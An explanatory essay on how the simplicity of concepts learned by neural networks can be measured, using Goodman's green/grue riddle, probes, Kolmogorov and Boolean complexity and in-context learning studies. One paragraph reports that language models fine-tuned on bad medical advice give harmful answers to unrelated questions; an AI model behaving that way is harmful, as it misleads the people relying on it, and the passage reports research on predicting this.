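# Measuring the simplicity and complexity of concepts learned by AI models

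## What a learned concept is and what its complexity could mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many numbers to sort or predict things. Engineers choose the network's layout and the procedure that adjusts the numbers using examples, but they do not set the numbers by hand or choose the resulting rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, starts from the fact that people specify how a model learns and then have to find out what it has learned.

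A *concept* here is a way a network has learned to sort its inputs, such as telling photographs with grass in them from photographs without. Researchers can measure how simple or complex a concept is in several ways. They can count the symbols in the shortest statement of the sorting rule, test how easily a small predictor can read the concept out of the network, estimate how long an explanation of the network's workings would have to be, or measure how precisely the network's parameters must keep their trained values. These measures can give different results for the same network, partly because people use the word "concept" for different things.

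### Inside an image classifier

ResNet50 is a standard network for labelling photographs. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, until it correctly labelled 78.9% of a set of test images. The network's basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). Neurons form *layers*, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier layers. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

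After training, the weights are fixed, but the *activations*, the numbers that the neurons output, change with each photograph. Each layer thus turns a photograph into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, quantities inside the network that they take to carry a concept. A feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, and the further a photograph's activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present. To find such directions, Fel and colleagues fitted a *dictionary*, a learned set of directions that outnumber the neurons. Theirs has 10,000, about five times the number of neurons in the layer just before the output. Adding these directions in the right amounts approximately reproduces a photograph's activations,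 and the amount of each direction is that feature's value. Some of their features respond to sky or grass, others to whiskers or insect legs. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the main one, is another way to find such directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into feature directions.

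To use a *probe*, a researcher first chooses a concept, then trains a small predictor to read it from a layer's activations. Fel and colleagues tested three depths of their ResNet50 with probes that can only take weighted sums of activations. The probes could read a colour feature at all three depths, but a more complex feature only near the end of the network.

Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can refer to single neurons, dictionary directions or the nodes of a circuit. Some researchers also use it for a property of the photograph itself. A dictionary is also only one of many possible decompositions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders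 even where the broader subspaces they occupy recur.

### Two rules for emeralds

Photographs contain too much detail for checking definitions by hand, but a two-bit version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) is small enough. Each emerald has a colour bit g, which is 1 if the stone is green and 0 if it is blue, and a time bit t, which is 0 if somebody first examined the stone early (before some fixed date) and 1 if late. The rule "green" outputs g. The rule "grue" outputs g XOR t, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. An early emerald is therefore grue if it is green, and a late one is grue if it is blue.

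| Emerald | g | t | "green" = g | "grue" = g XOR t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| blue, early | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green, late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue, late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the training cases are early, so they fall in the top two rows, where the rules agree. Adding more early emeralds or holding some back as a test will not distinguish the rules. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the riddle the same way, with the rival hypothesis equally compatible with all the evidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that people who build networks now face a question similar to Goodman's.

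The input t is 0 in every training case, and the error signal for a weight that multiplies t is proportional to t, so those weights stay at their random starting values (unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights as it goes). How the trained network treats a late emerald therefore depends partly on weights that the training data did not affect.

### The rule, the readable variable and the mechanism

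Suppose someone reports that a network "has learned grue". That could be a claim about any of three things.

It could be about the *rule*, meaning only the input-output function, which the grue column of the table gives in full. Freiesleben distinguishes defining a concept by the things it applies to from defining it by the properties that make it apply, and the rule is a concept in the first sense. The rule doesn't specify a formula, since different formulas, such as "g" and "(g XOR t) XOR t", can produce the same column.

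A learned concept could instead be a *variable* that a probe can read from some layer, but a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the variable or uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, used small networks with 32 binary inputs and two target outputs, one of them a copy of an input bit. A probe could read that bit with at least 98% accuracy from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network, because the random weights had not destroyed the information in the input. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings for trained models, which can carry linguistic properties that their task does not need. To show that a variable matters, a researcher has to change it and see how the output changes.

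The report could also be about the *mechanism*, the computation that produces the sorting. Lampinen and colleagues note that XOR has more than one natural construction. In the emerald example, the construction affects which variables can be read from the hidden layer, even though the rule is the same. One network has two hidden neurons, for "green or late" and "green and late", and outputs 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Another has hidden neurons for "green and early" and "blue and late", and outputs 1 when either is on. Both networks compute grue without error. In the first network, a single neuron shows whether an emerald is green and late. In the second, both neurons are off for a green late emerald and for a blue early one, so no probe of that layer, however powerful, could tell the two apart.

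The complexity of a network's rule can likewise differ from the complexity of its mechanism. Suppose a network computes grue (g XOR t) in its middle layer, carries t alongside it, and then combines the two with a second XOR. Its output is (g XOR t) XOR t, which equals g, so the rule is one symbol long even though the mechanism computes an XOR and then undoes it. A probe on the middle layer would find grue there, and altering that variable would disrupt the output. Grue would therefore pass Freiesleben's test for representing a concept, which requires that a part of the model respond to instances of the concept and that removing or altering the part change the concept's role in the prediction. It would pass even though the network sorts emeralds by colour whatever the value of t.

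The same gap appears without such a construction. The other output in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues was the parity of four input bits, which is whether an odd number of them are 1. Parity can be stated in one short sentence, but it needs a larger network, more training steps and more data than copying a bit does. By the end of training, both outputs were perfect on new cases, yet the copied bit accounted for far more of the variation in the next-to-last layer. A plot of the two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters separated by the copied bit alone, so someone who saw only that plot would think the network was simpler than it is.

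The mechanism is the hardest of the three to specify. Hu and colleagues warn that disabling a component can show that the behaviour depends on it but still leave several possible explanations of what the component does. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the area do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without one, it is hard to say how complex such a description is.

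### Why anyone wants the measurement

The late emeralds matter in practice because, when several rules fit the training data, the rule a network has learned determines what it does with new kinds of cases. Much research suggests that training tends to produce simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. If this bias is real, knowing which of two concepts is simpler would let people forecast how a model will behave where they have no data.

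*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict pneumonia fairly well.

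Geirhos and colleagues' own toy example is closer to the emerald case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the data: shape, the number of white pixels, and location. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the label. Location is an odd rule to call simple, because neither "top" nor "right" predicts the label alone. The rule needs the exclusive or of the two, which is also the form of grue. Most people would call shape the easier rule. Geirhos and colleagues also say that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have relied on location, so which rule is easy seems to depend on the learner.

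Perhaps for that reason, shortcut research has no unified formal definition of its subject, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. Even the standard examples are disputed. Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Earlier tests had set cues against each other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and found that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

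Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test of simplicity bias in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another had no effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks on the same task by their highest-ranked spectral components and reports that they do pick up the photograph. The two results may be compatible, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. A claim that a network "uses only the simple feature" therefore needs to specify whether it describes the rule the network computes or its internal representations.

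Measures other than simplicity can also predict how a model generalizes. When developers train a language model further on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, harmful answers can spread to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) predicted this spread without ranking concepts by simplicity. The further a question was from the training material in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, at whichever layer gave the strongest correlation.

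Where researchers have turned simplicity into a number, it has done well on small problems. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with the digit's colour as an unreliable hint. On their theory a learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost in bits, which is the fixed cost of stating the rule plus a further cost for every example that the rule predicts imperfectly. Colour is cheap to state and loses bits on each example; shape is dear and loses fewer. The switch from colour to shape should come when

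number of examples = (extra bits to state the shape rule) ÷ (bits saved per example).

Over all the variations they tried, including some with a third cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That formula breaks down when applied to the emeralds. "Green" and "grue" predict early stones equally well, so the saving per example is zero and no amount of such data will force a switch from one to the other. Only the fixed cost can favor either concept. Marty and colleagues say in a footnote that this cost depends on the learning algorithm, which may have any amount of prior knowledge built into it. They estimate the cost by how quickly a network learns the rule.

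The complexity of grue could be a fact about the network, determined by its weights and the computation they carry out. It could instead depend on the language of description, since a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if early, green if late) would need a longer definition for "green" than for "grue". Or it could depend on what an examiner knows. An examiner who has seen the network sort only early emeralds cannot yet tell whether the concept to measure is green or grue.

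## The length of the shortest rule

"Green" and "grue" fit the early emeralds equally well, so until a late one is observed, only a difference between the rules themselves can favour one over the other. An obvious candidate is length, since "green" takes one word to state and "grue" takes a clause with an exception. Measuring length requires fixing a language, finding the shortest statement of each rule in it, and counting the symbols.

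### Shortest programs

The most general version of the idea uses a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string that repeats "ab" sixteen times has a short program, such as "print ab 16 times". The shortest program for thirty-two characters picked at random usually has to contain all of them. A rule can be turned into a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. If the emeralds are listed in the order green early, blue early, green late, blue late, then "green" is 1010 and "grue" is 1001.

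K(x) depends on the programming language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in language A, that is, a program that reads B programs and runs them. Putting the shortest B program for x after the interpreter gives an A program that prints x, so K_A(x) can exceed K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages exchanged, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

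The theorem is reassuring for long strings. If c is ten thousand bits and the shortest program for a string is ten million bits long, changing the language alters that length by at most 0.1%. The theorem doesn't help with emeralds, because there are only sixteen possible rules over two bits (two possible outputs for each of four rows), and four bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Two languages can agree to within thousands of bits and still rank such short strings differently. One can even design a language that favors grue by taking an existing language, making the one-bit program "0" print 1001, and putting a "1" in front of every old program. Grue then has the shortest program of all, the shortest program for every other string is one bit longer than before, and the theorem still holds.

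Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) raise a related objection in *Cognitive Thermometers*, a paper on why human languages have words for some meanings and not others. They argue that when we ask what a mind finds simple, the constant only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the way the mind encodes objects.

K also cannot be computed in general. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on K, as does a compressed file together with its decompressor. But showing that no shorter program exists would require running all the shorter ones, and some never stop, with no general way to tell which. Suppose a program a billion bits long could compute K for any string. A few extra lines would make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least two billion bits. The enlarged program would be little more than a billion bits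 long, yet it would print a string that no program under two billion bits can print. So no such program exists, and a string that looks complex may always have a short program that nobody has found.

### Counting literals in a formula

For rules with yes-or-no inputs, a computer can calculate a substitute called Boolean complexity. This is the number of literals in the shortest formula that uses only AND, OR and NOT and has the same truth table as the rule. A *literal* is one appearance of a variable, plain or negated.

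In the basis {g, t}, where the colour bit and the time bit are the undefined predicates, "green" is simply g and costs 1 literal. "Grue" is

(g AND NOT t) OR (NOT g AND t),

which costs 4. No shorter formula will do. Changing g from 0 to 1 turns the output on for an early stone and off for a late one. If g appeared only once in the formula, changing it could push the output in only one direction, whatever the value of t. So g has to appear twice, once plain and once negated, and the same goes for t.

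In principle, a computer can always find the shortest formula by trying every formula in order of length until one matches the concept's truth table. But the work grows so fast with the number of variables that researchers mostly rely on shortcuts such as factoring. As a result, many published lengths are upper bounds on the shortest length.

The count also depends on the permitted operators. If XOR is permitted, grue is "g XOR t", which has 2 literals. If the only operator is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, grue needs five NANDs and green needs none. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that with nine operators, each of the 65,536 rules over four yes-or-no properties can be written in at most eight symbols. Some rules need sixteen symbols with NAND alone, and some need thirty-five with only OR and NOT. Green has a shorter formula than grue under all of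 these sets of operators, but a different choice of basic predicates can reverse the order.

### What people find easy to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) tested whether the count predicts how people learn. He showed people drawings of amoebas that varied in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. In each trial, the screen displayed every amoeba that belonged to an invented species and every one that didn't. The display lasted a fixed time, which was 10 seconds for a species with two members. The person then saw the amoebas again one by one and had to say whether each belonged. Feldman covered all 41 logically distinct types of rule with three or four features and two to four positive cases.

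People did worse as the shortest formula got longer. Its length also matches the order of difficulty found in earlier experiments on six types of concept that psychologists had studied since 1961. Each type has three features and four positive cases. Their shortest formulas have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, and the three types with 6 were about equally hard. The two easiest types are the emerald rules with an irrelevant third feature added. The first depends on a single feature, like green, and the second is an exclusive or, like grue.

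However, formula length left much of people's performance unexplained. People did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was. Formula length cannot account for this, because a rule and its negation have the same length. Even with this effect included, the analysis explained only about half of the variance in performance. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts.

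Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, turned the preference for short rules into a model of learning. (The first author is Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, and not Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented grue.) A small grammar generates candidate rules, and the learner weighs them by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule).

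The first factor on the right, the prior probability, falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in the rule. The second falls exponentially with the number of examples the rule misclassifies, so a few mislabelled examples don't eliminate it. The model's predictions agreed well with people's judgments about new cases, both on average and for individuals.

With emeralds, the preference for green comes entirely from the first factor. Suppose each additional literal halves the prior probability. Green is three literals shorter than grue, so it starts with odds of 8 to 1. Each early emerald multiplies both sides of the odds by the same number, so they are still 8 to 1 after a thousand emeralds. The model explains why a learner would bet on green, but only by assuming from the start that short formulas in {g, t} are more probable.

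### Language models that learn from a prompt

A language model can learn a concept from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and then label a new case by continuing the text. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) used it to ask Feldman's question again with numerical concepts.

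Their prompts use an invented word, "bnik". In one example, there are 17 plants and Alice has 13 of them, and the question of whether she has bnik of the plants is followed by the answer. The model sees ten examples with the answer "yes" and ten with "no", each with a total of between 5 and 100 objects, and then has to answer for a new case. Each concept therefore sorts pairs of numbers, the total n and the share x, into "yes" and "no".

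The operators in the description language are equality and inequality, "more than", "less than", multiplication by one of nine fractions, AND, and OR. Complexity here is the number of operators in the shortest description, so the scale differs from Feldman's count of literals. "Less than 5" has one operator. "Less than half" is x < ½ × n and has two. "Between 5 and 10" has three, because it joins two comparisons with an AND.

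Wang and colleagues listed each concept's answers for totals of 25, 50 and 100 objects. When two concepts from different complexity classes gave nearly the same answers, they dropped the longer one, because a good score on it would not show that it had been learned. For example, someone who had learned only "more than 5" would answer correctly for "more than 5 but not 7" at every number except 7. The researchers then sampled 18 of the remaining concepts for each complexity from 1 to 5.

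The experiment used four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2 family and two from Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 family. Average accuracy fell from 83% for one-operator concepts to 66% for five-operator concepts in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90% to 74% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | Correlation of complexity with average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | −0.961 | 0.009 |
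| Gemma 2, 27B | −0.898 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2, 7B | −0.884 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2, 72B | −0.854 | 0.065 |

These correlations look stronger than they are. They relate complexity to the average accuracy of each class, and the p-values match those for five data points. Averaging over 18 concepts removes the variation among concepts of equal length, so a correlation of −0.96 doesn't mean that length predicts accuracy on individual concepts that well. The longest concepts also tend to involve fractions of a total, so some of the decline in accuracy could come from the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues note that they used one prompt template and few models, and that a larger set of fractions might give some concepts shorter descriptions.

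The averages can hide large differences between concepts of the same length. *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025), a follow-up by the first author, compared "more than p" with "less than p", where p is a fraction of the total. Both concepts have two operators in the 2024 language. With p at one half, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 90.6% on "more than" and 44.2% on "less than", which is worse than chance. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 77.2% and 41.8%. A third model, K2-65B, had a smaller gap, with 92.8% and 78.4%. The OLMo gaps are more than twice as large as the drop from the shortest to the longest class in the earlier experiment, though that experiment used other models.

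When the prompt stated the concept in plain English, the larger OLMo model scored 92.2% and 90.2%. It could apply "less than half" and had trouble only inferring it from examples. Wang suggests that "less than" contains a hidden negation and is therefore longer after all. That may be right, and some evidence from human processing times supports it. But if researchers can add a symbol to the language whenever a concept turns out to be hard, length no longer predicts difficulty.

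Neither experiment reproduces the emerald problem, in which two rules fit every example. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) does, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and strings of five to seven bits. The short rule was "copy the first bit", and the long one was "take the majority of three particular bits". In one set of prompts, both rules gave the right label for every example, and GPT-4 then had to label a string on which they disagreed. It followed the first bit. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it had not simply failed to notice the longer rule. However, the short rule always used the first bit, so a preference for whatever comes first would have produced the same answers.

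Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on random sequences. Each symbol depended only on the previous one in some sequences, and on the previous three in others. A network trained on both kinds used only the last symbol when that was enough, but a network trained only on the second kind still used three symbols even when one was enough. At least in this experiment, the network's preference for the simpler hypothesis came from the simple tasks in its training, not from its design alone.

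Deora and colleagues' explanation resembles the bit-counting theory of Marty and colleagues. Each extra adjustable parameter in a hypothesis adds a penalty of about half the logarithm of the sequence length. If the extra parameters improve the predictions, the gain grows in proportion to the length and eventually exceeds the penalty. If the sequence depends on only one symbol, they don't improve the predictions, so the hypothesis with fewer parameters is favored. This preference for fewer parameters may or may not coincide with a preference for shorter formulas.

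### Measures that need only the outputs

For a trained network, we may have only a table of inputs and outputs, with no formula whose length we can measure. We can compute two measures of complexity directly from the table.

*Lempel-Ziv complexity* comes from file compression. To compute it, one writes the output column as a string and cuts it from left to right into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of pieces, though variants differ in the details. Regular strings break into fewer, longer pieces than irregular ones, so the count is a rough, computable stand-in for K.

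This measure cannot separate the emerald rules because it splits both strings into three pieces. The string for green, 1010, becomes 1, 0 and 10, and the string for grue, 1001, becomes 1, 0 and 01. The measure needs longer tables, but then the order of the rows can affect the result. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe work that applied it to quantifiers, which are expressions such as "most" and "at least four". The ranking of the quantifiers by complexity could change depending on how they were written as bit strings.

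A concept's *average sensitivity* is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It doesn't depend on the order of the rows. For green it is 1, since flipping g always changes the output and flipping t never does. For grue it is 2, since flipping either bit always changes the output.

| Rule | Literals | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| green: g | 1 | 1 |
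| green and late: g AND t | 2 | 1 |
| grue: g XOR t | 4 | 2 |
| majority of three bits | 5 | 1.5 |
| all of ten bits are 1 | 10 | about 0.02 |
| parity of four bits | 16 | 4 |

Sensitivity and formula length rank green and grue the same way, but they can rank other rules differently. "All of ten bits are 1" has a formula of ten literals, yet its output is 0 for all but one of 1,024 inputs, so flipping a bit rarely changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes its output. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is modest with the inputs in counting order, since the same blocks of outputs repeat. Its high sensitivity and its sixteen literals both fit the slow learning of parity that Lampinen and colleagues reported.

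Some of the best-known evidence that networks are biased towards simple rules uses measures of this kind. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) randomly set the weights of small networks with seven binary inputs and recorded which of the 2^128 possible truth tables each network computed. The probability of a table fell roughly exponentially as its Lempel-Ziv complexity rose. The bias had to be strong to be visible, because most of the 2^128 tables are complex.

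*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) extended this to trained networks. It predicted which functions training would find by combining their probabilities under random weights with a measure of how well each one fits the data. It also found that the bias towards simple functions fades with one common type of neuron when the initial weights are large enough for small changes to the input to produce large changes in later layers. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the bias depends on a network's components, such as the function each neuron applies to its sum, and that some choices favour complex functions. The bias towards simple functions therefore holds for many standard networks, but not for all networks.

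### From an easy rule to a short rule

The experiments with prompts measure the length of the rule that the experimenter used to label the examples, and the model may have learned a different rule. So even if a model learns short rules more easily than long ones, these experiments don't show that the rule it learned is short.

A model can score highly on a short rule even if it has learned a longer one. If it sorts by "more than 5 but not 7", it will score almost perfectly on "more than 5", and the experimenter will record that it learned a one-operator concept. Wang and colleagues removed such near-duplicates from the concepts they taught, but a model might still form one on its own. The emeralds are the extreme case, because a network that had learned grue would classify every early stone correctly and the experimenter would record that it had learned green.

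A low score is no more informative, because a model that fails on a long rule still sorts the cases somehow, perhaps using a short approximation or something longer than the target. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) asked GPT-4 to state the rule it had inferred. The model saw sets of objects described by size, colour and shape, learned which of them an invented adjective applied to, and labelled the next set. On rules that need only connectives such as AND, OR, NOT and XOR, it labelled 93.4% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, about the same as people. Its stated rule matched its own labels in 96.3% of cases, but by the end it was equivalent to the true rule for only 15 of these 34 rules.

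GPT-4 did badly on all three exclusive-or rules among the examples that Loo and colleagues print. For "a circle or blue, but not both", a rule of the same form as grue, GPT-4 finally answered that the adjective applied to circles that were large and green or medium and yellow. That answer has five literals, compared with four in the true rule, and fits only 71% of the known labels. A rule-learning program of the kind Noah Goodman and colleagues proposed, which had "if and only if" among its basic operators, found an exact rule.

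A model may also state a rule with more conditions than it needs. For the concept "small and blue", GPT-4 answered that the object had to be small, blue, and a circle, rectangle or triangle. Every object was one of those three shapes, so the shape condition is redundant and the shortest equivalent rule still has two literals. A model's own account is also weak evidence of how it sorts objects. Loo and colleagues note that models can produce plausible explanations for answers they were instructed to give, so the researchers checked each stated rule against the labels.

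A preference for short rules can produce a longer rule. Suppose a Bayesian learner is trained on cases in which three bits a, b and c always agree, and the rules "a", "b" and "c", each one literal long, all fit perfectly. If the learner gives these rules equal weight, ignores longer ones, and gives each new case the label with more total weight, it will answer 1 whenever at least two of the bits are 1. This is the majority rule, which takes five literals to write. Goodman and colleagues similarly argue that a person who spreads belief over several sharp rules will behave as though the category had fuzzy edges.

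Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring the simplicity of a word's meaning by how easily it is learned, rather than by the length of a formula. In one of the experiments they review, networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". The first is *monotone*, meaning that adding objects can never make it false, and all simple determiners in human languages are thought to be monotone in one direction or the other. In a regression on a wide range of quantifiers, ease of learning predicted how monotone a quantifier was much better than formula length did, and length added little once ease of learning was included. The order of difficulty was largely the same for transformers and for LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time.

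This is a good argument for their purpose, but learning speed has two drawbacks as a measure of what a network has learned. If "simple" means "quickly learned", then the claim that networks learn simple rules first is true by definition and predicts nothing. The measure also requires different learners to learn rules in the same order. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that they do, but admit that this is false without restrictions on the range of meanings. The order can easily change. For example, the toy network of Geirhos and colleagues learned location where a convolutional network could not have.

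Studies of simplicity bias over functions avoid confusing the target rule with the one the network learned, because they measure the complexity of the truth table the network computes. This is possible with seven binary inputs, which give 128 rows. It is easier with the emeralds, where testing one green and one blue late stone completes the table and the literals can be counted. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had 32 binary inputs, so the full table for one output has more than four billion rows. If even one row is untested, the network's rule may have an exception there, and stating it can take up to 32 more literals.

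## Why the length depends on the choice of basic predicates

So far we have counted literals with the colour bit g and the time bit t as the *basis*, the undefined predicates from which we define all the others. Nobody has given a reason for choosing these two, and the choice determines which rule is shorter. In another basis, with the same operators and the same stones, grue is a shorter rule than green.

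### Goodman's riddle

Shottenkirk (2009), in *Nominalism and Its Aftermath*, quotes Nelson Goodman's definition. "Grue" applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to other things just in case they are blue. Goodman's t is a moment, whereas the bit t used here records whether someone first examined the stone before or after that moment. No stone has to change colour, since a grue emerald first examined after that moment was blue all along. Some later writers have grue things turn from green to blue at that moment, but Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, agrees with them that this leaves the core of the riddle unchanged.

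Goodman accepted David Hume's argument that there is no proof that the future will resemble the past. He wanted to know why some generalizations gain support from their instances when others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is one. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if we can properly extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones.

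Observations of emeralds made before the date in the definition of "grue" support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet only "green" seems projectible.

Whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start from. Goodman made this point in reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed in 1947 that projectible predicates are the ones we can define without naming particular times or places. Carnap's rule would exclude "grue" for the reason many people first give, which is that its definition mentions a date. But someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would mention the date instead.

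### The symmetry in two bits

Write r for the grue bit, so that r = g XOR t and, in turn, g = r XOR t. If r and t are the basic predicates, grue is simply r and costs 1 literal, while green is

(r AND NOT t) OR (NOT r AND t),

which costs 4. There is also a third basis, with g and r undefined. Its users have to define lateness: a stone is late if it is green or grue but not both.

| Rule | Literals in {g, t} | Literals in {r, t} | Literals in {g, r} |
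|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| grue | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| late | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| green and late | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most rules don't care. Of the sixteen rules over two bits, only green, blue, grue and bleen change length between the first two bases.

Measures that don't use formulas also depend on the choice of basic predicates. Average sensitivity was 1 for green and 2 for grue because we counted flips of g and t. If we flip r and t instead, the two numbers swap. The choice also matters for a Bayesian learner who halves the prior probability of a rule for each extra literal. The learner starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of green when using {g, t}, and 8 to 1 in favor of grue when using {r, t}. Early emeralds never change these odds.

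### The argument and its premises

The argument against length as a measure of simplicity is as follows:

1. A rule has a length only in some basis.
2. The bases {g, t} and {r, t} can each express everything the other can, and they rank green and grue in opposite orders.
3. What people have observed so far does not favour either basis.
4. So length alone does not tell us which of the two concepts is simpler.

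The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so are they?

To compare rules by length, we have to choose a basis. If we allowed every basis and took each rule's shortest statement in any of them, all rules would be equally short, because any rule can be made a basic predicate and stated in one literal. Scorzato gives a general version of this argument, which he credits to several earlier writers, including the physicist Richard Feynman. Any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 with a suitable definition of the symbol Ξ. For example, if the laws are A = 0 and B = 0, Ξ can stand for A² + B², which is zero only when both are. Even if we also count the length of Ξ's definition, we still need a basis in which to write it.

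As with the invariance theorem, using the grue language adds only a fixed length to a description, because "green" has to be defined only once. Computational complexity concerns how description length grows as problems get bigger, and vocabulary has almost no effect on whether that growth is polynomial or exponential. The exception is when one language has less expressive power than the other, for example because it allows expressions to nest only two deep. Otherwise, the extra length from using grue matters in small problems but becomes less important in large ones.

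That is reassuring about large theories, but it doesn't settle the emerald example, where the whole dispute is over three literals. The fixed increase in length is also small only if the strange predicate has a short definition. Parity of 32 bits takes 1,024 literals when the basic predicates are the 32 bits, but only 1 when parity is itself a basic predicate. A learner with parity built in would rank the simplicity of many concepts differently than we do.

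The premise about observations is the one most philosophers have attacked. It is true of the notebook by construction, but the notebook doesn't contain everything we know, and something else may single out a basis.

### What might single out a basis

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still untested, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. "All emeralds are grue" meets every condition but the last. If two conflicting hypotheses have the same record and equally entrenched predicates, neither is projectible.

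This describes our habits fairly well, but gives no reason to think they are good. Goodman was content with that, since he thought induction had no justification beyond a fit between its rules and accepted practice. The description also has gaps. Scorzato asks how we should count past uses, and whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He adds that entrenchment would favour an old theory with many patches over a new theory that is simple and accurate, but scientists regularly choose the new one.

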